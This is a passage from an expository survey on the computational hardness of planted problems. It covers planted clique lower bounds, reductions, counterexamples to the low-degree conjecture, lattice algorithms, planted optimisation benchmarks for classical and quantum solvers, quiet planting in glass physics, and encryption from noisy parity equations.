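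The degree-d version of the algorithm looks for numbers that could be these averages for products of at most d variables. The averages of the xᵢ must add up to k, and any product that contains the variables of two unconnected vertices must average zero. The square of every polynomial of degree at most d/2 must have a non-negative average. In time n^(O(d)), a semidefinite program either finds suitable numbers or shows that none exist, in which case the graph has no k-clique.

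To prove that the algorithm fails, one has to invent averages that pass all these checks for a null graph with no clique close to that size. In 2016 Boaz Barak and colleagues found a systematic way to do this, called pseudo-calibration. For each set S of vertices, they chose the invented average to be a function of the graph whose correlation with any low-degree polynomial over null graphs equals that polynomial's correlation, over planted graphs, with the event that S lies in the clique. In the function's expansion in products of Xᵢⱼ, the coefficient of each product is (k/n)^v, where v is the number of distinct vertices in S and the product combined. The difficult part of the proof was showing that all the squares have non-negative averages.

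Kunisky and Mao note that these results still leave out some clique sizes just below √n. They show that the degree-d algorithm fails for

k ≤ n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n)),

where c is a constant. For fixed d, the exponent approaches 1/2 as n grows, but the bound stays below √n by a factor of e^(c√(d log n)). This factor grows more slowly than any power of n and faster than any power of log n. The result is strictly asymptotic. If c were 1, then for d = 4 and n = 10⁶ the bound would be less than one vertex.

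Proving that a graph has no large clique is a different task from detecting a planted one, and in some problems the proof is harder than detection. For cliques, the known polynomial-time limits for both tasks are of order √n. The matrix X of a graph with a k-clique has an eigenvalue of at least k − 1, and the largest eigenvalue of a null graph's matrix is about 2√n. In a null graph with a million vertices, this bound rules out cliques much larger than 2,000 vertices, although the largest clique has only about 33.

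### Statistical queries

Many algorithms use a data set only to estimate averages. A statistical-query algorithm can access the data only by choosing a function of a single sample and receiving that function's average to within some tolerance. Gradient descent on an average loss fits this description, and so do methods based on means and correlations.

The lower bounds come from a counting argument. Each possible planted solution gives a different distribution of samples. If these distributions differ from the null distribution in nearly unrelated ways, any one query can distinguish only a small fraction of them from the null. For all the others, the null average is an acceptable answer, so the algorithm learns almost nothing. It therefore needs a huge number of queries to cover all the possible solutions.

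Vitaly Feldman and colleagues studied a bipartite version of planted clique, where each sample is one vertex's list of neighbours on the other side, because a single graph is not a collection of independent samples. They proved that for cliques of size k ≤ n^(1/2−δ), a statistical-query algorithm needs more than a polynomial number of queries, unless the answers to its queries are more precise than n samples would allow.

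### Reductions from planted clique

A reduction is a fast procedure that turns a graph into data for another problem. If it turns null graphs into null data and planted graphs into planted data, any fast test for the other problem also detects planted cliques. In 2013, Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet used a reduction to show that a fast test for sparse PCA that matched exhaustive search would also detect cliques smaller than √n.

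The planted submatrix shows how a reduction can work. Let φ be the standard Gaussian density. For each pair of vertices, if there is an edge, draw a number from the Gaussian with mean μ, whose density is φ(x − μ). If there is no edge, draw it from the density

2φ(x) − φ(x − μ).

In a null graph, each pair of vertices has an edge with probability one half. The densities for the two cases, edge and no edge, average to φ(x), so the output is pure Gaussian noise. Inside a planted clique, every pair has an edge, so every number there has mean μ. The procedure therefore turns the planted clique problem into a submatrix problem without using the clique's location.

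The second density becomes negative when x exceeds about (ln 2)/μ, so the procedure has to cut it off there. For μ = 0.1, the cutoff is about 7. A graph with 10,000 vertices has about 50 million pairs, and 50 million Gaussian draws would almost certainly all fall below 7, so the error is negligible.

In 2015, Zongming Ma and Yihong Wu used a reduction from planted clique to find where submatrix detection should become hard. The threshold is a signal μ of order 1 or n/k², whichever is smaller. Choi and colleagues have since obtained the same threshold from the low-degree advantage.

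In 2020 Matthew Brennan and Guy Bresler extended reductions to a much wider range of problems, including several kinds of hidden communities. Many of these reductions assume a slightly stronger conjecture, that planted clique remains hard when the solver gets a hint about the clique's location, such as a division of the vertices into k groups with exactly one clique member in each.

Reductions are difficult to design because the output must have almost exactly the right distribution. Hsieh and colleagues give the example of proving that a random satisfiability formula with somewhat more than n clauses has no solution. Despite considerable effort, nobody has reduced the version with four literals per clause to the version with three.

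A polynomial-time reduction from planted clique also cannot show that another problem takes more than quasi-polynomial time, because exhaustive search solves planted clique in quasi-polynomial time. For spiked tensors, the low-degree calculation predicts longer times, of e^(n^δ), when the signal is weaker than n^(p/4) by a power of n. Wein describes planted clique as among the easiest of the hard problems, which may be why it works so well as a starting point for reductions.

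### How independent is this evidence?

Low-degree polynomials, sum-of-squares and statistical queries all indicate a threshold of √n for planted clique, but they should not count as three separate confirmations. Pseudo-calibration, a technique for proving sum-of-squares lower bounds, constructs its averages from the same low-degree correlations that make up the low-degree advantage. The low-degree method began as a by-product of these sum-of-squares proofs, and Kunisky and colleagues observed that it always seemed to agree with sum-of-squares on natural problems while requiring much less work. Low-degree tests and statistical-query algorithms are also provably closely related under suitable conditions. The Franz–Parisi criterion is nearly equivalent to the low-degree bound for Gaussian models, and AMP matches polynomials of fixed degree on some spiked matrices.

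These methods could therefore all miss a difference between planted and null data that low-order averages do not reveal. Mao's counterexample uses such a difference.

The sum-of-squares theorem still adds evidence because it holds unconditionally for a powerful family of algorithms. A bounded advantage would not have been enough to prove it, since the non-negativity of the squares needed a separate argument.

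Reductions are more independent, since they apply to every polynomial-time algorithm and do not involve polynomials in the data. The agreement on submatrix detection is therefore a real check of the low-degree method, but only if planted clique is hard, which reductions from planted clique cannot show. Because of these reductions, a fast enough algorithm for sparse PCA or submatrix detection would refute the planted clique conjecture. Statisticians have studied both problems for their own sake, so the failure to find such an algorithm is also evidence for the conjecture.

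## Which planted problems are easy where the theory predicts hardness?

Glassy landscapes, stalled message passing and small low-degree advantages all occur in planted problems that a fast algorithm solves. The oldest example is planted XORSAT without noise. *Simplest random K-satisfiability problem*, by Ricci-Tersenghi, Weigt and Zecchina, works out its landscape for equations with three variables each. At 0.818 equations per variable, exponentially many local minima appear, and a search that only moves downhill gets stuck. Above 0.918, a typical null system has no solution, and the planted solution lies among exponentially many local minima with the same energy and entropy as the lowest states of the null model. Backtracking search took exponential time to find the planted solution.

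Message passing also fails. If each message is written as the probability of 0 minus the probability of 1, an equation with three variables sends each variable the product of the other two messages, up to a sign. Two messages of 0.01 give a product of 0.0001, so small messages shrink toward zero however many equations there are per variable.

### Adding equations

Gaussian elimination ignores the landscape and adds equations together until variables cancel. Suppose the planted string is 1011 and the solver sees

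x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0
x₁ + x₂ + x₄ = 0
x₁ + x₃ + x₄ = 1 (all modulo 2).

In the sum of all three equations, x₂, x₃ and x₄ each appear twice and cancel, while x₁ appears three times, which is the same as once. So x₁ = 1. Two strings still fit, 1011 and 1100, and a fourth equation, x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 0, rules out 1100. For N variables, the method takes about N³ steps.

If the third right-hand side is wrongly given as 0, the sum gives x₁ = 0. The only solution of the four equations is then 0000, which differs from the planted string in three of its four bits. Since 0000 satisfies every equation, the solver can't detect the error.

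Elimination is more sensitive to errors in larger systems. With 1,000 variables, it typically computes each bit as a sum of about 500 right-hand sides. If 1% of these are wrong, the sum is correct with probability (1 + 0.98⁵⁰⁰)/2, or about 50.002%. The solver could instead draw random sets of 1,000 equations until one contains no errors, which takes about 23,000 attempts at a 1% error rate and about 6 × 10⁴⁵ at 10%.

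Noise makes an easy problem intractable in the worst case. According to *Introduction to Phase Transitions in Random Optimization Problems* (2007), unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to satisfy more than half as many equations as the best possible assignment does, and random guessing already satisfies half of all the equations on average. For random planted equations with a fixed error rate, the best known fast algorithms do no better than the low-degree method predicts. *Spectral Planting and the Hardness of Refuting Cuts, Colorability, and Communities* (2020) therefore suggests that such predictions describe the limits of robust algorithms.

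Elimination can still be useful under noise if the solver stops early, because a sum of only a few equations keeps some bias. *Hypergraph cycle enumeration for efficient inference of planted k-XOR with smooth trade-off* (2026) started from the question of whether partial elimination could produce usable two-variable equations. The resulting method estimates the planted string from an n × n matrix and has a time-data trade-off like the Kikuchi hierarchy's.

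Even a local search can sometimes solve a glassy problem. In *From spin glasses to hard satisfiable formulas*, Jia, Moore and Selman built 3-SAT formulas with a single solution and provably large energy barriers. Survey propagation failed on formulas with as few as 25 variables, but a local search solved the formulas efficiently, though only when its one parameter matched the height of the barriers.

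### Short vectors in a lattice

Until 2021, exact linear equations were the only known case where a polynomial-time algorithm succeeded although both sum-of-squares and low-degree polynomials provably fail. Zadik, Song and colleagues added a clustering problem in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021). Each sample is a vector with d entries. Its component along a hidden unit vector u is exactly +1 or −1, and its components perpendicular to u are Gaussian noise. The samples form two flat, parallel clusters, and the solver has to find u and the sign of each sample.

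Low-degree polynomials need about d² samples, as did the best earlier algorithm, and sum-of-squares fails with fewer than about d^1.5. Zadik and colleagues' algorithm needs d + 1, so for d = 100 it uses 101 samples instead of about 10,000. With d − 1 samples, no method, however slow, can find u with probability above one half.

A case with d = 2 shows how the algorithm works. Take the samples (0.2, 1.1), (1.4, 0.2) and (−2.2, 0.4). Three vectors in a plane always satisfy a linear relation, and these add up to zero when multiplied by 1, −2.5 and −1.5. Their components along u must satisfy the same relation, so the hidden signs obey

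x₁ − 2.5x₂ − 1.5x₃ = 0.

The only solutions are (+1, +1, −1) and its negative. Once the signs are known, two linear equations give u = (0.6, 0.8).

With d + 1 samples, finding the signs means splitting d + 1 known numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is the number partitioning problem. Trying every split takes exponential time. Zadik and colleagues instead use the LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982. It looks for short vectors in a lattice, the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. In their lattice, each vector contains a list of whole numbers and the weighted sum of those numbers multiplied by an enormous factor, so a vector can be short only if the weighted sum is almost exactly zero.

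LLL does not always find the shortest vector, and the one it returns may be up to 2^(d/2) times longer. That is good enough here because the weights are given to far more than d² binary digits. There are only about 2^(d²) lists of d + 1 whole numbers up to 2^d, so the only ones whose sums come that close to zero are almost certainly multiples of the true signs. The precision is a serious practical limit, since for d = 100 the proof uses more than two billion binary digits per weight.

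*Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) gives a similar algorithm that allows the clusters to have a little thickness. With d + 1 samples there is one relation, and some wrong list will satisfy it to within about 2^(−d²) by chance, so the thickness has to be smaller than that. With 2d samples there are d relations, and a wrong list is unlikely to come close to satisfying all of them, so the algorithm works with a thickness that shrinks only as 2^(−cd) for some constant c. If c were 1, this thickness would be about 10⁻³⁰ for d = 100.

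If the thickness shrinks only as a power of d, no lattice method is known to work. Zadik and colleagues point out that a closely related problem with this much noise is provably hard if certain worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, a standard assumption in cryptography.

Lattice methods had already succeeded on two problems where other kinds of evidence discussed earlier suggested hardness. They recover a signal from the absolute values of noiseless measurements at the information-theoretic limit, where AMP fails. They also solve a noiseless regression problem with discrete coefficients from a single measurement, although an overlap gap prevents local search from solving it.

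### Codes that look random in small pieces

Hopkins's low-degree conjecture was meant to exclude these brittle methods by adding noise at a constant rate and requiring symmetry. Most attacks on the conjecture use a property of error-correcting codes that three bits can illustrate. If three random bits must have an even sum, any two of them are still independent coin flips. A polynomial of degree 2 therefore can't distinguish the three bits from three independent coin flips, but checking whether all three sum to an even number can.

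Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, used a binary code in which any set of fewer than n/30 bits of a random n-bit codeword is exactly uniform, yet an efficient decoder can correct errors in up to n/60 positions. A random string is almost never within n/60 positions of a codeword, so one can detect the planted model despite the noise by running the decoder and checking whether its output is close to the input. The example lacks the symmetry that the conjecture requires, because the decoder must know the order of the bits.

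Holmgren and Wein's other example refuted the conjecture as Hopkins had stated it for real-valued data. The noise in that version replaced a small fraction of the entries and left the rest untouched. But a single real number can encode both a symbol of a codeword and its position, so the decoder can restore the order after any shuffle. They proposed adding a little noise to every entry instead, which prevents this encoding from working.

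*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) gave the first counterexample to the conjecture for graphs, by hiding a polynomial in a random graph. The construction draws a random polynomial p over a finite field with about n elements and evaluates it at about n/2 random points. The edges between a small set of special vertices and n/2 other vertices encode each point α and its value p(α) in binary. All other edges are coin flips, and a random relabelling hides the vertices' roles. If p has M random coefficients, its values at any M − 1 distinct points are independent, so any M − 1 edges of the graph are exactly uniform, and M can be almost as large as n.

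To detect the polynomial p, the solver guesses the special vertices and their order, then runs a list decoder, which can find p even if most of the pairs contain errors. For n = 1,024 there are 20 special vertices. If the noise resamples 1% of the edges, it leaves about 82% of the pairs untouched. But there are about 10⁶⁰ ordered guesses, and in general the search takes time n^O(log n).

This refuted the broader version of the conjecture, which also predicts longer running times, but left the polynomial-time version open. Hsieh and colleagues proved that no such counterexample exists for fully symmetric bit strings.

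Buhai and colleagues also challenged the common belief that polynomials of degree about log n succeed whenever computing a leading eigenvalue does. All eigenvalues of their null matrix lie between −1 and 0, while the planted matrix has one slightly positive eigenvalue. Computing the largest eigenvalue distinguishes the two matrices, even with some noise, but polynomials of degree up to about n^(1/3) have almost no advantage in telling them apart. Polynomials estimate a leading eigenvalue by taking high powers of the matrix, and distinguishing an eigenvalue of 1.001 from 1, for example, requires a power in the thousands. The entries of the null matrix are not independent, so this example falls outside Hopkins's conjecture.

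### Too many points in one place

*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives an example that does not involve a code. In robust subspace recovery, a small fraction of the samples lie in a hidden low-dimensional subspace and the rest are spread over all n dimensions. In the simplest case, the subspace is a single point, the origin.

For each sample, the null model draws a random scale from a standard Gaussian, then draws n Gaussian numbers of that scale. The planted model puts a fraction n^(−c) of the samples at the origin and draws the others from a distribution that largely compensates for them. With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, there are about 920 samples, of which about nine are at the origin. Counting the samples at the origin takes one pass through the data. Yet the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to a degree of order n^c/log n.

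Many samples in the null model already have small scales and lie near the origin. A polynomial changes smoothly, so its value at the origin is nearly the same as at nearby points. Jia and Vijayaraghavan conclude that low-degree polynomials fail to capture algorithms that look for too much probability in too small a region.

The test still works if each point moves a little, or if fresh null samples replace a fixed fraction of the data. But the entries of each null sample are not independent, because they share a scale, so the example again falls outside the precise conjecture.

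### Mao's graph

Mao met every condition of the polynomial-time conjecture in July 2026. The planted graph comes from the following procedure, for a fixed whole number r of at least 3:

1. Give each vertex i a point xᵢ, a string of m bits, where m is proportional to log n.
2. Choose K polynomials of degree at most r in those bits, with K of order (log n)^r. Evaluating them at xᵢ modulo 2 gives a vector vᵢ of K bits. Lists of such values form a Reed–Muller code.
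3. Flip a coin B_ab for each pair of coordinates a < b. Join vertices i and j if the sum of B_ab(v_ia v_jb + v_ib v_ja) over all pairs is odd.
4. Relabel the vertices at random.

Mao proves that one can choose the polynomials and points so that every set of up to L vectors is linearly independent, where L is about K/(4 log₂ n). A random choice of points almost always works, because there are roughly n^L = 2^(K/4) sets of this size, and the vectors in any one of them add up to zero with probability close to 2^(−K).

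Any t edges, with 2t at most L, touch at most 2t vertices, whose vectors are linearly independent. A change of coordinates turns these vectors into basis vectors. Each of the t edges then depends on its own coin flip, so the t edges are exactly uniform. The low-degree advantage is zero up to a degree of order (log n)^(r−1), which is more than the conjecture requires.

Without noise, the graph would be easy to recognise, because its adjacency matrix has rank at most K modulo 2, while a random graph's has rank close to n. Noise destroys the low rank. In a graph with a million vertices, for example, resampling 1% of the edges changes about 5,000 entries in every row.

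Mao's test uses much shorter pieces of the graph. It takes about a·log₂ n vertices as anchors, where a is a constant, and √n other vertices. For each of the others, it records one bit per anchor, showing whether the two are joined. It then computes the product of every set of up to s of these bits, where s is also proportional to log n, and writes the products in a column. This gives a matrix with √n columns and more than √n rows. The test reports a planted graph if the columns are linearly dependent modulo 2.

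In the null model, the columns are almost always linearly independent. In the planted model, a polynomial of degree at most r in the bits of a vertex's point determines whether that vertex is joined to a given anchor. A product of up to s such polynomials has degree at most rs. With suitable constants, the polynomials of degree at most rs form a space of dimension below n^(1/4), so the √n columns must be linearly dependent.

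A column stays clean if noise resamples none of its vertex's edges to the anchors, which happens with probability (1−ε)^(a log₂ n) at resampling rate ε. For small ε this is a small negative power of n, which leaves more than n^(1/4) clean columns, still too many to be independent. The damaged columns cannot remove a dependence among the clean ones, so the test works without identifying the clean columns. The elimination takes fewer than n² steps, and the whole test takes O(n²), about as long as reading the graph.

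It tolerates a constant but tiny amount of noise. For r = 3 and an explicit family of polynomials that Mao suggests, the proof requires ε below one in a million and a above a million. This refutes the conjecture that no fast test exists at any fixed noise rate, but the theorem does not cover heavier noise, such as 10%.

Mao developed the final construction in discussions with the AI model GPT 5.6. An earlier model, GPT 5.4, had answered that a related approach could not combine the symmetry with efficient decoding.

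### Do these examples affect cliques and communities?

| Planted problem | Method that solves it | Noise it survives | Condition of the conjecture that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| XORSAT | Gaussian elimination | error rates well below 1/n | constant noise |
| Two flat clusters | LLL | exponentially small | constant noise |
| Binary codeword | decoder | constant | symmetry |
| Polynomial values in a graph | search and list decoding, in time n^O(log n) | small constant | none |
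| Samples at the origin | counting short samples | constant | independent null entries |
| Reed–Muller graph | rank of products | small constant | none |

The usual reply is that these problems contain special structure that cliques, spiked tensors and communities are not known to have. In Mao's graph, for example, once the points and labels are fixed and before the noise is added, all of the roughly n²/2 possible edges depend on only about K²/2 coin flips, which is a power of log n. In a graph with a planted clique of √n vertices, all but about n/2 of the possible edges are independent coin flips, so there is much less room for a hidden identity that connects many edges.

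Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that an efficient algorithm can still detect after noise is added. As stated, this condition is nearly circular, because checking it requires knowing what efficient algorithms can detect. Nobody has found a natural condition that avoids this problem. Excluding algebraic structure also would not be enough for models with dependent null entries, since the samples at the origin have no obvious algebraic structure.

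Statisticians had studied the counterexample with two flat clusters for its own sake, rather than to challenge the theory. One research team had suggested that the problem had a computational gap. Lattice reduction closed the gap only because the clusters had no thickness.

Zadik and colleagues note that planted clique is noiseless in a similar sense. Resampling a constant fraction of the edges reduces the clique to an unusually dense group of vertices. Even if Hopkins's conjecture had been true, it would have implied only that finding such dense groups is hard. They have no concrete reason to think that lattice methods could find cliques, but they see no principled way to infer the hardness of planted clique from low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds.

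Buhai and colleagues argue that for planted clique, decades of failed attempts to find a better algorithm may be as strong as any other evidence of hardness. A new problem has no such record, and they advise significant caution when a low-degree bound is the main evidence that it is hard, as can happen in cryptography.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Researchers have often described the hard phase of sparse problems such as planted k-SAT as requiring exponential time. If that means time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, it is now known to be false. Computational Complexity gives the running time of the OpenAI algorithm that refuted the hypothesis as

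(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

for formulas with n variables, m clauses and any fixed number k of literals per clause. To find a solution, a solver can fix the variables one at a time and check after each step that the formula is still satisfiable.

The algorithm also counts solutions. If the teacher draws clauses uniformly among those that x* satisfies, the posterior is uniform over all solutions, so a variable's marginal is the fraction of solutions in which it is true. Counting gives this marginal exactly, whereas belief propagation only approximates it. Even the Bayes-optimal estimate therefore takes 2^(o(n)) time.

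The same follows for planted colouring with a fixed number of colours, because a k-SAT formula can express it with a number of variables proportional to n. It also follows for noisy XORSAT with a number of equations proportional to n. The formula uses one extra variable per equation to mark an error and a small circuit to count the errors, so the solver can look for the string that violates the fewest equations. But the algorithm does not cover all problems in NP. Subset Sum, which includes number partitioning, still takes about 2^(n/2) time because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

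The saving grows extremely slowly. Taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, the exponent is n multiplied by the following factor:

| Variables n | log log n / √log n |
|---|---|
| 65,536 | 1.00 |
| 10⁶ | 0.97 |
| 10¹² | 0.84 |
| 10⁷⁷ (about 2²⁵⁶) | 0.50 |

At a million variables, 2^1,000,000 becomes about 2^967,000. Halving the exponent takes about 10⁷⁷ variables.

The result does not contradict the low-degree predictions for these problems either. For noisy XORSAT with a number of equations proportional to n, those predictions give a running-time exponent of order n only up to powers of log n, and the new algorithm reduces the exponent by less than a factor of √log n.

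The refutation does not contradict conjectures that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, because 2^O(n log log n/√log n) grows faster than any polynomial. It also does not affect planted clique, where exhaustive search was already faster than this.

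## Where are hard planted problems used or met in practice?

People who test optimisation machines or design encryption schemes need planted problems that are hard for everyone except the person who planted the solution. Physicists use planting to prepare glasses that simulations can't produce by cooling, because they can't cool slowly enough. Planted problems also arise unintentionally in generative models.

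### Instances with a known optimum

Several companies sell special-purpose machines that minimise an energy with couplings between pairs of spins. Engineers call the same task QUBO (quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation) when the variables are 0 and 1. To score such a machine, a tester has to know the lowest energy, and finding it for a large random instance can take longer than the test itself. A tester who plants the solution already knows the lowest energy, whatever the size of the instance.

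The usual score is the time to solution, which is the time needed to find the optimum at least once with 99% probability. If a run of length t succeeds with probability p, the time to solution is t × ln(0.01)/ln(1−p). If p is 10%, about 44 runs are needed.

The planted configuration in a benchmark has to be an exact minimum, unlike x* in a noisy inference problem. Most constructions achieve this by summing terms that are each minimised by the planted configuration.

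Hamze, Raymond and colleagues (2019), in *Wishart planted ensemble*, start from a planted list of N signs, t. They draw M Gaussian vectors w and remove from each its component along t, so that w·t = 0. The energy of a configuration s is, up to a constant,

(1/2N) Σ (w·s)²,

summed over the M vectors. It is never negative, and it is zero at t and −t. Expanding the squares gives a coupling for every pair of spins.

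The difficulty depends on α = M/N. At temperature T, the possible values of the overlap m with t satisfy

m = tanh( αm / (T + 1 − m²) ).

For small m the right side is about αm/(T+1), so zero overlap is stable whenever T is above α − 1. If α is below 1, it is stable at every temperature, and a search that cools slowly is never pushed towards t. Hamze and colleagues found that instances are easy at both extremes of α. When α is large, the couplings approach those of a simple magnet whose spins all tend to align with t. When M is very small and the couplings are rounded, a huge number of other configurations also reach the minimum, and finding any of them counts as a success.

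Tile planting works on lattices, which suit machines whose spins have few neighbours. *From Near to Eternity* (2017) introduced it, and Perera, Hamze and colleagues (2019) studied the square lattice in detail in *Computational hardness of spin-glass problems with tile-planted solutions*. They shade alternate squares like a chessboard, so that every edge belongs to exactly one shaded square. In each shaded square, one coupling of strength 1 favours opposite spins, and the other three, of strength 1 or 2, favour equal spins. No configuration satisfies all four couplings, and setting all spins equal violates only one, of the smallest strength, so it minimises the energy of every shaded square and therefore of the whole lattice. The number of couplings of strength 1 controls how many other minima each shaded square has.

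A third family uses noiseless XORSAT. In *3-Regular 3-XORSAT Planted Solutions Benchmark of Classical and Quantum Heuristic Optimizers* (2021), Kowalsky, Albash and colleagues draw n/2 equations in n/2 bits, with three bits in each equation and each bit in three equations. They add one extra bit per equation to turn the three-way terms into pairwise ones, which gives a QUBO with n variables. They describe the landscape as a golf course, because almost nothing in it guides a search towards the solution.

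The last step is to hide the answer. The first two constructions usually plant the configuration with all spins up, so the tester moves it to a random configuration with Nishimori's gauge transformation. Perera, Akpabio and colleagues (2020) published *Chook*, a generator for all three families that includes this step for planted ground states. Skipping it can make a comparison of solvers misleading. In *Comparing classical and quantum QUBO solvers*, Hellstern, Schacht and Zaefferer (2026) found that the commercial exact solver Gurobi solved all three Wishart instances with 48 variables when the answer was all zeros, which is also the solver's trivial starting guess. After they moved the answer to a random string, Gurobi solved only one of the three.

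### Classical and quantum solvers compared

With the answers hidden, Hellstern and colleagues gave Gurobi ten minutes on each of ten instances with 48 variables and α = 0.7. It found four optima and proved none of them optimal. Parallel tempering, which runs Metropolis searches at several temperatures and lets them exchange configurations, found all ten in every 60-second run. On larger instances, its success rate within 60 seconds fell quickly:

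| Variables | α = 0.7 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 100% | 53% |
| 56 | 100% | 13% |
| 64 | 93% | 13% |
| 72 | 87% | 0% |
| 80 | 53% | 0% |
| 96 | 7% | 0% |

At α = 0.5, Gurobi found none of 31 optima, even though some runs lasted an hour.

For the quantum method in this comparison, Hellstern and colleagues simulated a version of QAOA with fixed settings on an ordinary computer, without hardware noise. They used as many layers of operations as qubits. On Wishart instances with 8 to 16 qubits, the probability of measuring the optimum halved for about every three and a half qubits added. In the main benchmark, QAOA never found a better solution than the better of two classical heuristics.

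In 2020, Kowalsky and colleagues tested a D-Wave quantum annealer against classical solvers on XORSAT instances. They fitted the median time to solution to 10^(an+b), where n is the number of variables. The coefficient a was 0.0171 for a classical program running on a graphics processor, 0.0248 for parallel tempering and 0.08 ± 0.04 for the annealer. Adding 100 variables therefore multiplies the time by about 50 for the graphics processor program, about 300 for parallel tempering and somewhere between 10⁴ and 10¹² for the annealer. Part of the annealer's disadvantage comes from its wiring, since each variable may need several physical qubits to reach all its neighbours.

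Planted instances are also used to study how analog machines get stuck. *The geometry and dynamics of annealed optimization in the coherent Ising machine* (2025) analyses an optical optimiser on Wishart instances. At high laser gain the system enters a spin-glass phase, and a descent that starts with no information about the planted solution fails to find it.

### When planting makes the instance too easy

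A construction that guarantees the optimum may also give the instance structure that lets a specialized algorithm find it quickly. Gaussian elimination solves every XORSAT benchmark in polynomial time, and exact algorithms for planar graphs do the same for tile planting on the square lattice. These instances are still useful for comparing general-purpose solvers that do not exploit such structure, but they cannot support a claim that a machine beats every classical method. Pelofske, Hahn and Djidjev (2024), in *Increasing the Hardness of Posiform Planting Using Random QUBOs*, note that a planar-graph algorithm solved two earlier benchmarks for quantum annealers in polynomial time.

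Other planted instances are easy even for ordinary solvers. Posiform planting builds a QUBO from two-literal clauses, which a classical algorithm can solve in linear time. Perera and Hamze's team reports that instances made from frustrated loops are easier than other standard benchmarks, and that instances made by joining small solved patches are easier than fully random ones.

Wishart instances have a less obvious shortcut. A semidefinite program can replace the products sᵢsⱼ in the energy with the entries of a matrix, then minimise the energy over all matrices that have ones on the diagonal and no negative eigenvalues. The sum of squares stays non-negative for every such matrix, so the program's minimum is exactly the planted energy. The program can therefore prove in polynomial time that the planted configuration is optimal, although Gurobi proved this for none of the 61 instances in the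 scaling study.

Finding the configuration is still a separate task, which requires finding a vector of signs orthogonal to all M Gaussian vectors. In suitable coordinates, this is the problem of two flat clusters from the previous section, with N samples in N − M dimensions. Lattice reduction solves it if the numbers are precise enough. Hellstern and colleagues did not test lattice reduction, so the failures in their tests from 72 variables onwards are good evidence that the problem is hard for general-purpose solvers, but only weak evidence that no fast algorithm exists.

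Pelofske and colleagues tried to make planted instances harder by mixing in unplanted ones. They divided the variables into small groups, gave each group random couplings, and found each group's optimum with an exact solver. They then combined these optima into one solution, planted it in a posiform QUBO that covers all the variables, and added the random problems to that QUBO. The combined solution minimises every part and is the only minimum of the posiform part, so it is the unique optimum of the sum. The exact solver limits how large the random groups can be.

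### An equilibrium glass without the wait

Below its glass temperature, a simulated glass takes exponentially long to reach equilibrium, so physicists cannot obtain a typical equilibrium configuration by cooling. Quiet planting avoids the wait by choosing the configuration first and then the couplings. Zdeborová and Krzakala call this "equilibration for free".

In a spin glass with three-way interactions and four interactions per spin, one can plant a configuration by choosing random spins, then choosing each coupling so that the spins satisfy it, except for a random 5.5% that they violate. The energy per spin is −(4/3)(1 − 2 × 0.055), or about −1.187. This is below −1.159, which Zhou and Liao list as the energy at which the model breaks up into glassy states, so the configuration lies inside the glass. For a million spins, setting the roughly 1.3 million couplings takes an ordinary computer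 about a second. The couplings look like coin flips, and the planted configuration behaves like a typical equilibrium configuration of the glass at temperature 0.70. The method works down to the condensation point, below which the planted state stands out.

Physicists can then run ordinary dynamics from the planted configuration and measure how the system's overlap with it changes over time. The overlap decays to zero above the glass temperature, more slowly as the temperature falls, and settles at a positive value below it. In 2010 Krzakala and Zdeborová used planted states to calculate how an equilibrium glass behaves as it cools further, including the energy that remains after very slow annealing.

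They then showed that, in these models, relaxation in the glass is exactly equivalent to melting. The same gauge transformation turns the system's loss of memory into the melting of a fully magnetised state. The glass temperature corresponds to the point where the magnetised state stops being metastable, and the condensation point to the true melting point.

A similar trick works for particles in a liquid. If a random fraction of them are frozen in place once the liquid has equilibrated, the positions of the others are already an equilibrium sample given the frozen ones, just as x* is a posterior sample given the data. Walter Kob and Ludovic Berthier used this in 2013 to simulate a small glass-forming liquid in equilibrium. As they froze more particles, the overlap between independent configurations jumped from low to high, as the theory of the glass transition predicts.

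### Encryption from noisy equations

In learning parity with noise, the planted solution is a secret string of n bits. Each sample consists of a random n-bit string a and the sum modulo 2 of the secret bits at the positions where a is 1. This sum is flipped with probability η. The problem is noisy XORSAT with about n/2 variables in each equation. For constant η, the best known algorithm, due to Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman, takes time 2^(O(n/log n)).

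Two people who share the secret can use it to encrypt messages. To send one bit, the sender generates 25 new noisy equations and adds the bit to every right-hand side. The receiver subtracts the correct sums and takes a majority vote. With η = 10%, the vote gives the wrong bit about once in six million messages. If the right-hand sides were coin flips, the message would be perfectly hidden, so an eavesdropper who learns anything about the message can distinguish planted equations from random ones.

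For this problem, detection is as hard as recovery. Suppose an attacker has a fast test for planted equations and wants to find the first bit of the secret. The attacker guesses the bit, then flips a coin r for each equation, adds r to the first bit of a, and adds r times the guess to the right-hand side. If the guess is right, the new equations are still valid noisy equations. If it is wrong, the right-hand sides become random bits. The test distinguishes the two cases, and the attacker can repeat this for every bit. So if a scheme is secure whenever detection is hard, it is also secure whenever recovery is hard.

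Public-key encryption needs more structure, because anyone must be able to encrypt while only one person can decrypt. In 2010 Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson based such a scheme on equations with three variables each, using about n^1.4 equations and an error rate of about n^(−0.2). The secret key is a set of about n^0.2 equations whose left-hand sides cancel. The sender publishes noisy right-hand sides for a random string and hides the message bit in one of them. The receiver adds up the right-hand sides in the secret set, which cancels the string and leaves the message bit plus any errors in the set. With suitable constants, there are usually none.

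Random systems with n^1.4 equations already contain cancelling sets of this size, so a planted one is hard to notice. Under the Kikuchi trade-off from the section on tensors, the known attack uses groups of ℓ ≈ n^0.2 variables and so takes time n^(O(n^0.2)). Bangachev's low-noise method would need about n^1.8 equations.

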